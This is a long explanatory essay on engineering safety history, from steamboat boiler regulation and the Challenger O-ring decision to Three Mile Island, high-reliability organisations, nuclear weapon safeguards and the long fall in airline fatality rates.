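Age is the average age of the boats, load is a measure of how many people they carried, and the last term applies only from 1853. The estimate of b was −0.176, so the explosion rate fell by about 16 per cent a year with age and load held constant. The estimate of e was −1.049, so explosions were about 65 per cent less frequent after the 1852 Act than expected from the other factors. The corresponding drop for deaths was about 83 per cent, and both drops were statistically significant. The 1838 Act had no detectable effect.

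The economists also projected the pre-1852 pattern forward to estimate what would have happened without the law. They projected an explosion rate of 0.0095 in 1853, more than four times the actual rate, and 0.0037 in 1860, less than twice the actual rate. Multiplying the projected rates by the mileage gives about 131 explosions over those eight years, compared with the 47 that occurred. The boats would probably have become safer without the law, but much later.

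Langlois and colleagues conclude that the 1852 Act worked, but that the system it replaced had never been out of control and had been "steadily increasing boiler safety". But the explosion rate in their own table barely improved in eleven years, averaging 0.0084 in 1839–41 and 0.0078 in 1850–52. Their equation shows continuous progress probably because it adjusts for the growing number of people on board, which doesn't change the risk those people faced. Burke seems wrong about the early years, when the trade made great progress without federal rules, but his account fits the 1840s quite well.

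They also suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. This is doubtful because much of the improvement came before the Franklin Institute reported in 1836, and few boatmen could have read its findings before 1849. More plausibly, they also credit mechanics who made many small improvements, such as making boiler ends from wrought iron instead of cast iron.

### How far to trust the numbers

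The paper is a first draft, and some of its figures need care. It gives the same mileage for 1830 as for 1828, even though traffic was growing quickly, so someone probably copied the wrong line. If the true mileage was between those of 1829 and 1831, the explosion rate for 1830, the highest in the series, would be about a third lower. The paper also reports a result of 5.31 for a statistical test of whether the pattern changed after 1852, but its own figures give about 3.9, which is still above the 2.71 needed for significance.

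Death counts are less reliable than counts of explosions. The paper puts the *Moselle*'s dead at 151, while other accounts give 81 or 85, a difference equal to nearly a quarter of all the deaths recorded for 1838. Early records probably missed some explosions. If so, the early boats were more dangerous than the table suggests, and the improvement was larger.

The effect of the 1852 Act is also hard to separate from that of the doctor pump. Boats were already adopting the pump when Congress required a water supply that worked at landings, and the equation has no term for the pump. The Act's estimated effect may therefore include some of the pump's, though the Act may also have forced the remaining boats to install one. Bernhardt reports that Denault's thesis found no proof that the inspection service had reduced the accident rate. A year later, Denault co-authored a paper that used largely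 the same data and reached a different conclusion. A large effect in 1853 still seems likely because the fall was so sudden, but the exact figure of 65 per cent is not reliable.

### How travellers came to accept the danger

Few passengers could have calculated their risk, and dramatic accidents affected them more than averages did. White (2019) argues in *Blood and Steam* that fear of sudden, random death was the only reason for steamboat regulation, and that Americans had not changed their minds about government. Fear explains the timing of the 1838 Act well, but not why western boat owners supported a new inspection system in 1852. They wanted the government to pay for inspections, and may have hoped that licensing would stop their competitors from hiring cheap, unqualified engineers.

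People kept travelling by steamboat despite the danger. *In the Unlikely Event* (Kuenker, 2016) describes this as a bargain in which Americans gained mobility and accepted an unlikely but inescapable danger. Steam transport more than halved travel times within a generation. Most travellers never experienced a disaster, but newspapers and pictures made disasters familiar to everyone. People learned to think of an explosion as something that would happen, but probably not to them. They still demanded safety measures.

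Twentieth-century drivers accepted a similar risk. In 1851 steamboat boiler explosions killed 0.084 people per million person-miles, while American cars killed 0.18 people per million vehicle-miles in the mid-1920s and 0.06 in 1957. The steamboat figure understates the total risk of steamboat travel because it leaves out fires and collisions with sunken trees.

The word "bargain" may also suggest more choice than people had. Until the railways arrived, a family moving west had few other ways to travel. Passengers also could not judge the state of a boiler. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat a steamboat safety bill, said he always asked whether the machinery was in good order before he boarded. He had never had an accident, but this was weak evidence that asking helped, since most passengers who did not ask had never had one either.

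### Boilers and software

Leveson wrote her article on steam engines in the early 1990s, when engineers were starting to let computers control aircraft, medical machines and nuclear power stations. She thought they were repeating the mistakes of the high-pressure engine builders.

Her first parallel is that engines improved faster than boilers, just as computer hardware improved faster than the methods for writing reliable software. She recommended keeping safety systems simple. A Canadian utility's shutdown system for a nuclear reactor had about 6,000 lines of code, which engineers could check thoroughly. The system planned for the British reactor Sizewell B had about 100,000, and she considered it beyond the checking methods of the time.

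Boiler and software engineers also both added safety devices before they understood the failures. Early boilers had plugs that were meant to melt in time to prevent an explosion, but often did not. Some aircraft makers had several teams write the same program separately and had the computer follow the majority result. This protects against errors only if the teams make different mistakes, and experiments Leveson cites cast doubt on whether they do.

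The parallel about blame is also strong. Steamboat owners and engineers got most of the blame for explosions, while boiler designers got little. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987 after its designers had replaced the usual hardware safety locks with software. Its operators could not make up for that decision, just as a steamboat engineer could not run a pump from a shaft that wasn't turning.

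Leveson wanted risky technologies made safer rather than banned. She thought Watt's campaign against high pressure had achieved little, and preferred the example of Elihu Thomson, an electrical inventor who considered high-voltage current dangerous but worked on devices to make it safer. The doctor pump fits this approach, since it let boats keep their high pressure and quick departures.

One important difference, she writes, is that an accident in a computer-controlled system could do far more damage than a boiler explosion. This weakens the case for learning from accidents the way boiler makers did.

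Tests also prove more about boilers than about programs, a difference she does not draw out. A boiler that holds at 165 psi will almost certainly hold at 110 on the same day, but a program that handles one input correctly may fail on the next, because a wrong instruction can matter in one case and not in another. Mathematical proofs can cover every input for some programs, but only if somebody has correctly written down what the program should do. Unlike boilers, software does not rust, and its makers can correct every copy at once. But every copy also starts with the same mistakes, whereas a cracked plate weakens only one boiler.

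## How pressure to arrive wears down safety margins

Production pressure is the push of schedules, costs and output targets against safety margins. It works mostly through small decisions, such as whether a steamboat engineer damped the fire at a landing. Damping it lost some time at every stop, and the boat would nearly always have been fine without it.

### Why prevention loses

Suppose a ferry crew spends ten minutes on a safety check before each of its 250 sailings a year. The chance of a serious accident is 1 in 100,000 per sailing with the check and 1 in 10,000 without it. A crew that drops the check saves about 42 hours a year and has a 78 per cent chance of going ten years without a serious accident, so most such crews will have no accident in that time to show them that they made their ferry ten times as dangerous.

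The delay is certain and visible to everyone on board, but nobody can point to an accident that the check prevented. Someone who ran a thousand ferries would notice the difference, because dropping the check would raise accidents from two or three a year to about 25.

Managers who can see the accidents may still decide that preventing them costs too much. Collisions were common on American railroads after the Civil War, but managers resisted public calls for reform, Schwantes writes in *Can All Be As Safe By Any Other System*. They argued that American methods were cheaper and more efficient than foreign ones, which they called inflexible and said would require expensive new communications and dispatching facilities. They may have been right about cost, since many American lines were long and carried few trains. But according to Schwantes, they failed to improve safety until the states and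 the federal government began to regulate them directly.

Railroad companies also bore little of the harm. Brakemen joined freight cars by standing between them and guiding a metal link by hand, and many lost fingers or were crushed. Courts usually held that workers had accepted the risks of the job. Automatic couplers existed by the 1870s, but a company gained little from fitting them unless other companies' cars in its trains had matching ones. Congress required them in 1893, and coupling deaths then fell sharply.

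### Rasmussen's model

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pictured an organisation as moving within a space with three edges. Beyond the first it goes bankrupt, beyond the second its staff have more work than they will accept, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe.

Staff keep changing how they work, because instructions never cover every situation and several jobs compete for their time. Rasmussen compared these small variations to the random movements of gas molecules. On their own, they would not move the organisation in any particular direction. But managers favour the variations that save money and staff favour the ones that save effort, which moves the organisation away from the first two edges and towards the third.

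Managers can see bankruptcy coming in the accounts, and staff can feel when they are overworked, but neither can easily tell how close they are to an accident. Hazardous plants usually have several layers of defence, so breaching one has no visible effect. Whether a shortcut is safe may also depend on what people in other departments have stopped doing.

Rasmussen's main example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. But Rasmussen traced the accident to decisions throughout the system that led to excess passengers, overloaded trucks, time pressure, and the ship's transfer to a port with an unsuitable berth. He thought that even if one such error had been prevented, the accident would probably have started some other way.

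Rasmussen said court reports on Zeebrugge, Chernobyl and the chemical plants at Bhopal and Flixborough showed organisations drifting towards accidents in "an aggressive, competitive environment". Chernobyl is an odd example because it was a Soviet state power station with no competitors, though official targets can apparently have much the same effect as a market. Court reports also leave out companies that noticed the drift and stopped it, so his model is better at explaining how a safety margin can disappear than how often it does.

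### Challenger's O-rings

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported that June, traced the accident to a joint in one of the two booster rockets. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup. Neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings.

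| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a test, the joint opened under pressure instead of closing | Thiokol expected no significant problems, though NASA engineers objected |
| November 1981 | Gas had burned 0.053 inches into a ring | The reviews before the next flight did not consider it |
| February 1984 | Gas had damaged rings in two joints | They accepted damage of up to 0.090 inches, because a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated damage had sealed in a test |
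| January 1985 | Gas had got past main rings on the coldest flight so far | They called the risk acceptable, partly because of the backup rings |
| April 1985 | Gas had burned 0.171 inches into a main ring and damaged its backup | They changed a leak test, and a manager waived the resulting launch restriction for six flights in a row |

The acceptable amount of damage rose from zero originally to 0.090 inches by 1984, with a margin of about 5 per cent. NASA officially stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup in December 1982, but its managers kept relying on it.

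In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. Her 1996 book on *Challenger* made the term popular, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. People find something that should not have happened, study it, and decide it is tolerable. They then compare the next problem with the one they accepted, rather than with the original design.

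Vaughan argues that the danger was much less obvious at the time than it seems now. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Later, damage became so common that it looked normal. NASA did stop flights for clearly dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, so it put the schedule first mainly when the evidence was ambiguous. Staff believed they had done everything possible because they had followed all the rules. Senior officials knew about the damage but relied on the project's own engineers to judge how serious it was.

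The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared NASA's reasoning to "a kind of Russian roulette". The shuttle's 24 safe flights were weaker evidence than they seemed. *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* (1988) gives the long-run failure rate of mature solid rocket motors as 1 in 50, or 1 in 25 for a flight that uses two. At that rate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is still 38 per cent.

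### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers feared that the rubber rings would seal too slowly in the cold. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later compared this to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol advised NASA not to launch if the rings were colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

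George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project and had signed the six waivers, asked, more or less, whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He later told the Presidential Commission that people had quoted this out of context, and that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without it.

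Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior vice president, Jerry Mason, then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers came back and recommended launching.

Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening it was trying to prove that the motor would fail. Edsall and Howard had a similar disagreement about the burden of proof for leaded petrol. Boisjoly was right to be worried, but he could not have proved that the motor would fail. As Feynman pointed out to him, five of the joints held the next day, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

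Mason said NASA's comments had made little difference to him, while Boisjoly thought the managers were under a lot of pressure. Either way, the engineers' objections did not reach the officials who made the final decision. The Presidential Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference.

### The risk at 31 degrees

The managers had looked for a link with temperature only among the flights with damaged rings, and those showed no clear pattern. A link appears when the undamaged flights are included. Rings suffered heat damage or leaks on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven with problems would be about 1 in 300. This figure overstates the evidence a little, because the commission chose the dividing line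 after seeing the data.

The 1988 committee fitted a curve to the damage on earlier flights. For a launch at T degrees Fahrenheit, with the leak test then in use, the chance of gas burning into the main ring of any one joint between booster segments was

p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.17T − 8.3))

This gives 1 per cent at 75°F, 33 per cent at 53°F and 95 per cent at 31°F, the estimated temperature of the *Challenger* joint. A burned ring alone did not destroy a shuttle. On earlier flights, gas had got past about 29 per cent of the burned rings, and in about 29 per cent of those cases it had also burned the backup ring. Multiplying the 95 per cent by these two rates gives a chance of about 8 per cent per joint that gas would burn the backup ring at 31°F.

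The last step was the hardest to estimate, because no backup ring had ever failed. If a burned backup ring failed one time in ten, the chance of losing a shuttle with six such joints would be about 5 per cent. The chance would be about 13 per cent if the ring failed three times in ten, and 39 per cent if it always failed.

In 1989 three statisticians estimated that these joints had at least a 13 per cent chance of failing catastrophically at 31°F. If NASA had postponed the launch until the temperature reached 60°F, their estimate would have been at least 2 per cent.

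These estimates depend on extending a curve 22 degrees below the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, call this an "enormous extrapolation" and argue that the usual statistical models are badly suited to it. The statisticians also knew which cause to look for. Before the accident, engineers suspected a different one, a leak test that could blow holes in the protective putty. After NASA raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, over half the missions had problems in the joints between segments, compared with one of the first nine.

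The design expert Edward Tufte later argued that a simple chart of damage against temperature would have stopped the launch. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, reply that the engineers had tried to get the temperatures for all the flights but did not have them all. Their test results also conflicted. In a bench test at 50°F, a ring took more than ten minutes to regain contact with the metal, but the rings in motors fired on the ground at 47 to 50°F had held.

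Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, argued that night that nobody had qualified the motor to fly below 40°F. That was a good reason for NASA to postpone the launch, even without a precise estimate or proof of what the cold would do.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing was at risk of losing orders to a more efficient Airbus, and decided to put new engines on its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines were larger and sat further forward, which affected how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down if that sensor showed it was too high. False readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

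A September 2020 report by the US House transportation committee named production pressure as one of five main themes in its investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training, which gave Boeing a strong reason to play down anything new. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing still assumed that airline pilots would react within about four seconds. Its engineers later made MCAS about four times as powerful.

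Production pressure was one of several causes. Indonesian investigators listed nine factors in the Lion Air crash, including a wrongly calibrated sensor and mistakes by maintenance staff and crew.

After the first crash, the US aviation regulator estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and relied on new instructions to pilots to reduce the risk. Unlike NASA, which had gone ahead without a good estimate of the danger, the regulator had one. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

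### Spending safety on speed

Risk compensation is the tendency to respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, as when drivers use better brakes to go faster. Rasmussen expected people to use up wider safety margins in this way, and warned that the result could be worse than before if the new equipment made it harder to recover when something went wrong.

The miners' safety lamp is an early example. In 1815 the chemist Humphry Davy surrounded a lamp's flame with fine wire gauze, which kept the flame from igniting the gas in coal mines. Mine owners then sent men into seams that had been too gassy to work. In 1835 a parliamentary committee counted 447 deaths in the mines of Durham and Northumberland in the 18 years before the lamp, and 538 in the 18 years after. Coal output also rose, probably by more than a fifth, in which case deaths per ton fell. The owners seem to have used much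 of the added safety to mine more coal, and some of those seams might have stayed closed without the lamp.

In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman made the strongest claim about risk compensation. From the mid-1960s, US rules required new cars to have seat belts, padded dashboards and steering columns that collapsed in a crash. Peltzman projected earlier trends forward and found that total road deaths were about as high as he would have expected without the rules. He concluded that fewer people died inside cars, but that drivers took more risks and killed more pedestrians.

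Drivers would have to change their behaviour a lot to cancel the full benefit of a safety device. If a device makes each crash 20 per cent less deadly for the people in the car, drivers would have to have 25 per cent more crashes to cancel the benefit (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). The device doesn't protect pedestrians, so they would suffer the full increase.

Later studies mostly found less compensation than Peltzman did. In 2003 the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared US states that introduced seat-belt laws at different times, and found that greater belt use reduced deaths among people in cars, with no clear increase in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. Peltzman's result also depended heavily on his projection, because death rates per mile were already falling and nobody knows how far they would have fallen anyway.

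Compensation can still be large. In a 1980s experiment in Munich, taxis with antilock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and observers who did not know which taxis had the brakes saw riskier driving in those that did. This is better evidence than Edward Tenner's remark about early buyers, because the taxi drivers had not chosen their brakes. Drivers probably compensate more for better brakes than for a collapsible steering column because they can feel the brakes every time they use them, but never notice the column until they crash.

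### When delay kills

Caution can also lead to deaths. If a technology would save 10,000 lives a year, delaying it six months for more testing would lead to about 5,000 deaths that it could have prevented. The delay is worthwhile only if the testing prevents more harm than that.

Driverless cars may be another example. Cooper and Levy (2022), in *Fast or Accurate*, describe the same problem inside the car, where one camera may detect a pedestrian before another does. The computer needs time to reconcile the two, but if it waits for certainty, the car may hit the pedestrian. They also cite a forecast that driverless cars could save 585,000 lives worldwide between 2035 and 2045. That forecast came from Intel, which had a stake in the industry, and it depends on the cars working well. Cooper and Levy want regulators to see how engineers balance speed against accuracy, instead of letting manufacturers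 certify their own cars.

Developers can sometimes save time without reducing safety. In 2020, governments and companies paid to manufacture Covid-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. They would have thrown the doses away if the trials had failed, but the money at risk was small compared with the cost of the pandemic. The main trials still enrolled tens of thousands of people, and the first vaccines were ready in under a year.

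Safety improvements can also allow more speed, as when better brakes let trains run faster. Rasmussen thought that people could work more safely and produce more if they could see the limits of safe operation and practise near them. People who know where the limits are can work fairly close to them, but they tend to wear away a large margin if they cannot see its purpose.

Accidents also cause delays. American airlines could not fly passengers on the 737 MAX for about 20 months, and the grounding cost Boeing billions of dollars. After *Challenger*, NASA did not launch another shuttle for 32 months, much longer than the delay if it had postponed the launch until April.

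## Why complex systems still have accidents

Production pressure played a large part in the loss of *Challenger*, but the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems would have accidents even if a careful organisation ran them with no deadline. He called an accident normal, even if it was very rare, when it resulted from the system's complexity and tight coupling rather than from anyone's gross error.

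### Complexity and coupling

Designers expect parts to break and people to make mistakes, so they add backups and alarms. Perrow focused on small failures that combine in ways nobody foresaw. A plant with 1,000 valves has almost 500,000 pairs of valves, and nobody can work out beforehand what would happen if both valves in each pair were in the wrong position.

Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in unplanned or hidden ways. On an assembly line, a fault in the middle holds up the later stages, and everyone can see why. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one process to warm another, so a fault in the first can appear as a puzzling temperature in the second. Tight coupling, the lack of slack that spread the 2010 flash crash from one market to others, lets a failure grow before anyone understands it. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, a later summary of the theory,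 sorts systems by both properties:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear power station, chemical plant, aircraft |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |

Perrow expected normal accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A dam failure can kill thousands of people, but the cause is usually plain because one component failed. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so someone can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

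He also thought such systems were nearly impossible to organise well. Tight coupling requires central control and rehearsed responses, because there is no time to discuss what to do, but complexity requires people near the trouble to be free to work out what is happening.

Adding safeguards helps less than it seems to. Suppose a pump fails to start one time in 100. If a second, equally reliable pump fails independently of the first, both will fail one time in 10,000. But if a shared fault, such as a damaged power cable, also disables both pumps one time in 1,000, both will fail about one time in 900. Safeguards also add parts that can themselves fail or confuse people. Perrow cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

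### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory after studying why a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, partly melted down on 28 March 1979. The reactor heated pressurised water in one loop of pipes, and heat from that loop turned water in a second loop into steam for the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, which held water with a cushion of steam above it, kept the pressure in the first loop steady.

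Shortly after 4 a.m. the pumps in the second loop stopped, probably because water had leaked into the air lines that controlled some of the loop's valves. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically within about eight seconds. Radioactive decay in the fuel kept producing heat, at first about 6 per cent of the reactor's normal output, so the core still needed cooling. Pressure rose in the first loop, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened as designed. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open.

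| Time since the pumps stopped | What the operators could see | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 13 seconds | A light indicated that the relief valve had lost the power that held it open | The valve was still open and letting out coolant |
| 14 seconds | Emergency pumps for the second loop were running | Two closed valves blocked their water for the first eight minutes |
| 2 to 6 minutes | The pressurizer was filling up | Water in the reactor was starting to boil, and steam was pushing water into the pressurizer |
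| 10 minutes | An alarm reported water on the floor of the reactor building | The escaping coolant had overflowed its tank |
| About an hour | The coolant pumps were shaking | They were pumping steam as well as water |

Two minutes into the accident, other emergency pumps started forcing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the first loop. The operators had learned in training not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because that would eliminate the steam cushion and make the pressure much harder to control. One of them therefore switched off one pump and cut the other's flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

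The operators at Three Mile Island had no gauge to show how much water covered the core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* says designers had seen no need for one because the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators instead judged the level from the pressurizer, which was filling up because the reactor was losing water.

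The operators had other clues. Pressure was falling while the pressurizer filled, and the pipe below the relief valve was far too hot. But the valve had been leaking for weeks, so they were used to a hot pipe. About 100 alarms went off within minutes, and one operator later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

At 6:22 a.m. someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. It is still unclear whose idea this was, and one operator said the crew did it because they could think of nothing else to do. They waited almost another hour before turning the emergency water back up, and over half the core melted. The building around the reactor contained nearly all the radioactivity. The NRC estimates that people nearby received an average dose of about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray, and reports no detectable health effects.

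Perrow counts four failures and says the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Three had happened before. The fourth was in a newly installed safety device, apparently the valve light, which engineers had added after an earlier valve failure. The light showed what signal the valve had received, but not whether the valve had moved.

### Could anyone have prevented it?

Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) contains good evidence that the accident was preventable, although he wrote that it "was not a preventable one". In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency water. The plant was running at only 9 per cent of capacity, which helped them find the open valve before the core was damaged. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, wrote memos urging the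 company to warn its other customers. The memos passed between departments for over a year, and the company sent the warning only after Three Mile Island.

Perrow answered that a warning is easy to pick out afterwards. Power companies sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events every year, and no one had a reasonable system for analysing them. The right advice was also less obvious than it looks. Some Babcock & Wilcox experts feared that leaving the emergency pumps on would damage the plant in another way. When operators at another plant followed the new instructions a few months later, the instructions proved dangerous and were revised to be more like the old ones.

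This shows that writing a good rule was hard, but not that the accident was inevitable. A light connected to the valve itself would probably have given the operators enough information to prevent it. Perrow also predicted about sixteen further serious accidents or near-accidents at American plants within five years. Whether he was right depends on what counts as a near-accident, but no other American commercial reactor has melted down since. The NRC credits better training, better instruments and resident inspectors, though it is partly judging its own work.

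### Aircraft carriers and air traffic control

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that did dangerous work and hardly ever had serious accidents. The group's explanation became known as high-reliability theory. Its most striking case was the US Navy's aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a short, moving deck among fuel and bombs. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that almost the entire crew also changes every 40 months.

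Aircraft carriers rely heavily on redundancy. A landing plane catches a cable connected to machinery that a team has set by hand for the plane's weight. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can pull the hook off the plane, and if it is too light, the plane can roll into the sea. Up to a dozen people around the ship listen in as the teams report their settings. By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had handled 250,000 of these landings, with about a million settings, and had no record of losing a plane to a wrong setting. Experienced crew recalled perhaps six or seven serious setting errors across the fleet in twenty years.

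Training on a carrier is continuous, and most people on board are teaching one job while learning another. When one carrier shortened its preparation by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw higher risks to the crew and equipment. Crews also watch for small failures. Experienced sailors half-listen to several radio channels at once and react almost instantly to anything unusual.

The ship has a steep hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck must halt flight operations immediately on seeing a danger, without asking permission, and will not be punished for a false alarm. This is the best reply to Perrow's point about organisation, because it suggests that people can work under central command and still act on their own when they know something their superiors do not.

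The researchers also studied air traffic controllers, who train for a long time, work in stable teams and keep planes about five miles apart. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) reply that this distance makes the system loosely coupled, since a controller has time to correct a mistake. They say much the same of aircraft carriers in peacetime, which can delay flights or send planes elsewhere. A sailor's freedom to stop a landing is usually safe because the plane returns to empty sky, but the same freedom can be dangerous at a busy airport, where a pilot who abandons a landing may meet another plane taking off from a crossing runway.

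Leveson and colleagues also object that the researchers chose organisations with good records. Nobody had checked whether organisations with bad records had many of the same habits. A good record could also apply to only part of an organisation's work. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original studies covered units such as flight operations rather than whole organisations. The *Enterprise* was successful with landings but had recently run aground on a rock off San Diego.

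### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal, which looked like a success for high-reliability theory because no weapon had ever exploded by accident. He searched formerly classified archives for accidents and near-accidents, then asked whether backups, training and learning had worked as high-reliability theorists would expect or had failed in the ways Perrow described.

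One near-accident happened during the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, later found to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off sounded instead. The pilots knew there would be no practice alerts during the crisis, so they assumed that war had begun. An officer stopped the planes by driving towards them and flashing his lights.

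In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed near Thule, Greenland. The ordinary explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. The bomber had been flying near Thule as a backup for the American radar station there, which watched for Soviet missiles. If the base stopped communicating, the crew could report whether it had survived. But if one of the plane's bombs had caused a nuclear explosion at the base, commanders would have lost contact with both the base and the bomber, and might well have concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked.

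In *Limits of safety*, Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted this history better, for three reasons: extra safety devices often added hidden ways for several parts to fail together, tight coupling let one failure quickly cause others, and the organisation learned less from accidents because people protected the interests of their own part of it.

Leveson and colleagues point out that the same near-accidents could show either how lucky the United States was or how well its defences worked. Luck is the more natural explanation for the Volk Field case, where the last defence was an officer in a car, but at Thule the bombs' design did help.

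UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns against treating the absence of nuclear explosions in populated areas since 1945 as a sign that one is unlikely. If the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion were 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would still be about 45 per cent. At 4 per cent a year, that chance would fall to about 4 per cent. The record is therefore decent evidence against an annual risk of 4 per cent, but not against one of 1 per cent, which most people would still find appalling.

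### The always/never dilemma

A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and must never detonate otherwise. According to the Nautilus Institute, these demands conflict because a weapon that is ready to launch at once is more likely to go off by mistake, while heavy safeguards could leave it useless in a crisis.

Early bombs had sensors that let them arm only after detecting the speed or change of height expected in a real attack. The sensors helped protect bombs in storage, but an accidental fall from a plane could look much like a deliberate drop. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two bombs. One came down on its parachute after going through several steps towards detonation. A government safety engineer, Parker Jones, later wrote that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

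Unauthorised use was a separate danger, since the United States had placed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, the Kennedy administration wanted greater assurance that nobody could use them without the president's consent. Sandia, which engineers many of the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, developed Permissive Action Links, locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. Many officers disliked them because a lock could jam or a code could arrive too late.

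In the 1970s Sandia's engineers found a better protection against accidents. They surrounded the parts that fire a weapon with a barrier against stray electricity. Power can cross the barrier only through a "strong link", a switch that closes after receiving a particular pattern of signals, which a crash or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. The barrier also encloses a "weak link", a part that the weapon needs in order to explode but that fails early in a fire. A burning weapon should therefore become harmless before the heat makes the strong link fail. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) describes this system and several others.

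These devices eased the dilemma because they barely affected a weapon's readiness, but their adoption was still slow. Robert Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer, pressed for years to replace or refit older bombs, while the armed forces worried about cost and reliability and kept many of them in service. The President and the Bomb, a website on nuclear command, notes that Sandia's own documentary covers this resistance. The National Security Archive calls the film a sophisticated public relations effort but adds that it includes internal critics such as Peurifoy.

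Neither theory accounts for this very well. The engineers made the weapons safer without relying on perfect crews or simply adding more copies of the same safeguard. The weak link works because of how its material behaves in heat, whatever the crew knows or does.

### Why flying became safer

Perrow classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, so they should be among the systems where accidents are hardest to remove. MIT News reports a study by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the risk of dying on a commercial flight anywhere in the world:

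| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

Air passengers' risk of death fell to about one thirty-ninth of its earlier level, even though the last period includes both 737 MAX crashes. In the two safer groups of countries, out of three in MIT's study, the risk was about one death per 80 million boardings. Fortune (2025) noted that improvement had not slowed over the decades, soon after a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Reagan airport in Washington.

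High-reliability theory can explain part of this. Airlines train crews in simulators, encourage them to report small errors, and have millions of flights a year to learn from. Designers have also removed some of the conditions that Perrow blamed. He observed that a jet engine is simpler than a piston engine, and that separation rules and fixed lanes have loosened the coupling between planes. The Washington collision happened where there was too little separation. Investigators found that a helicopter route passed as little as 75 feet below a landing path.

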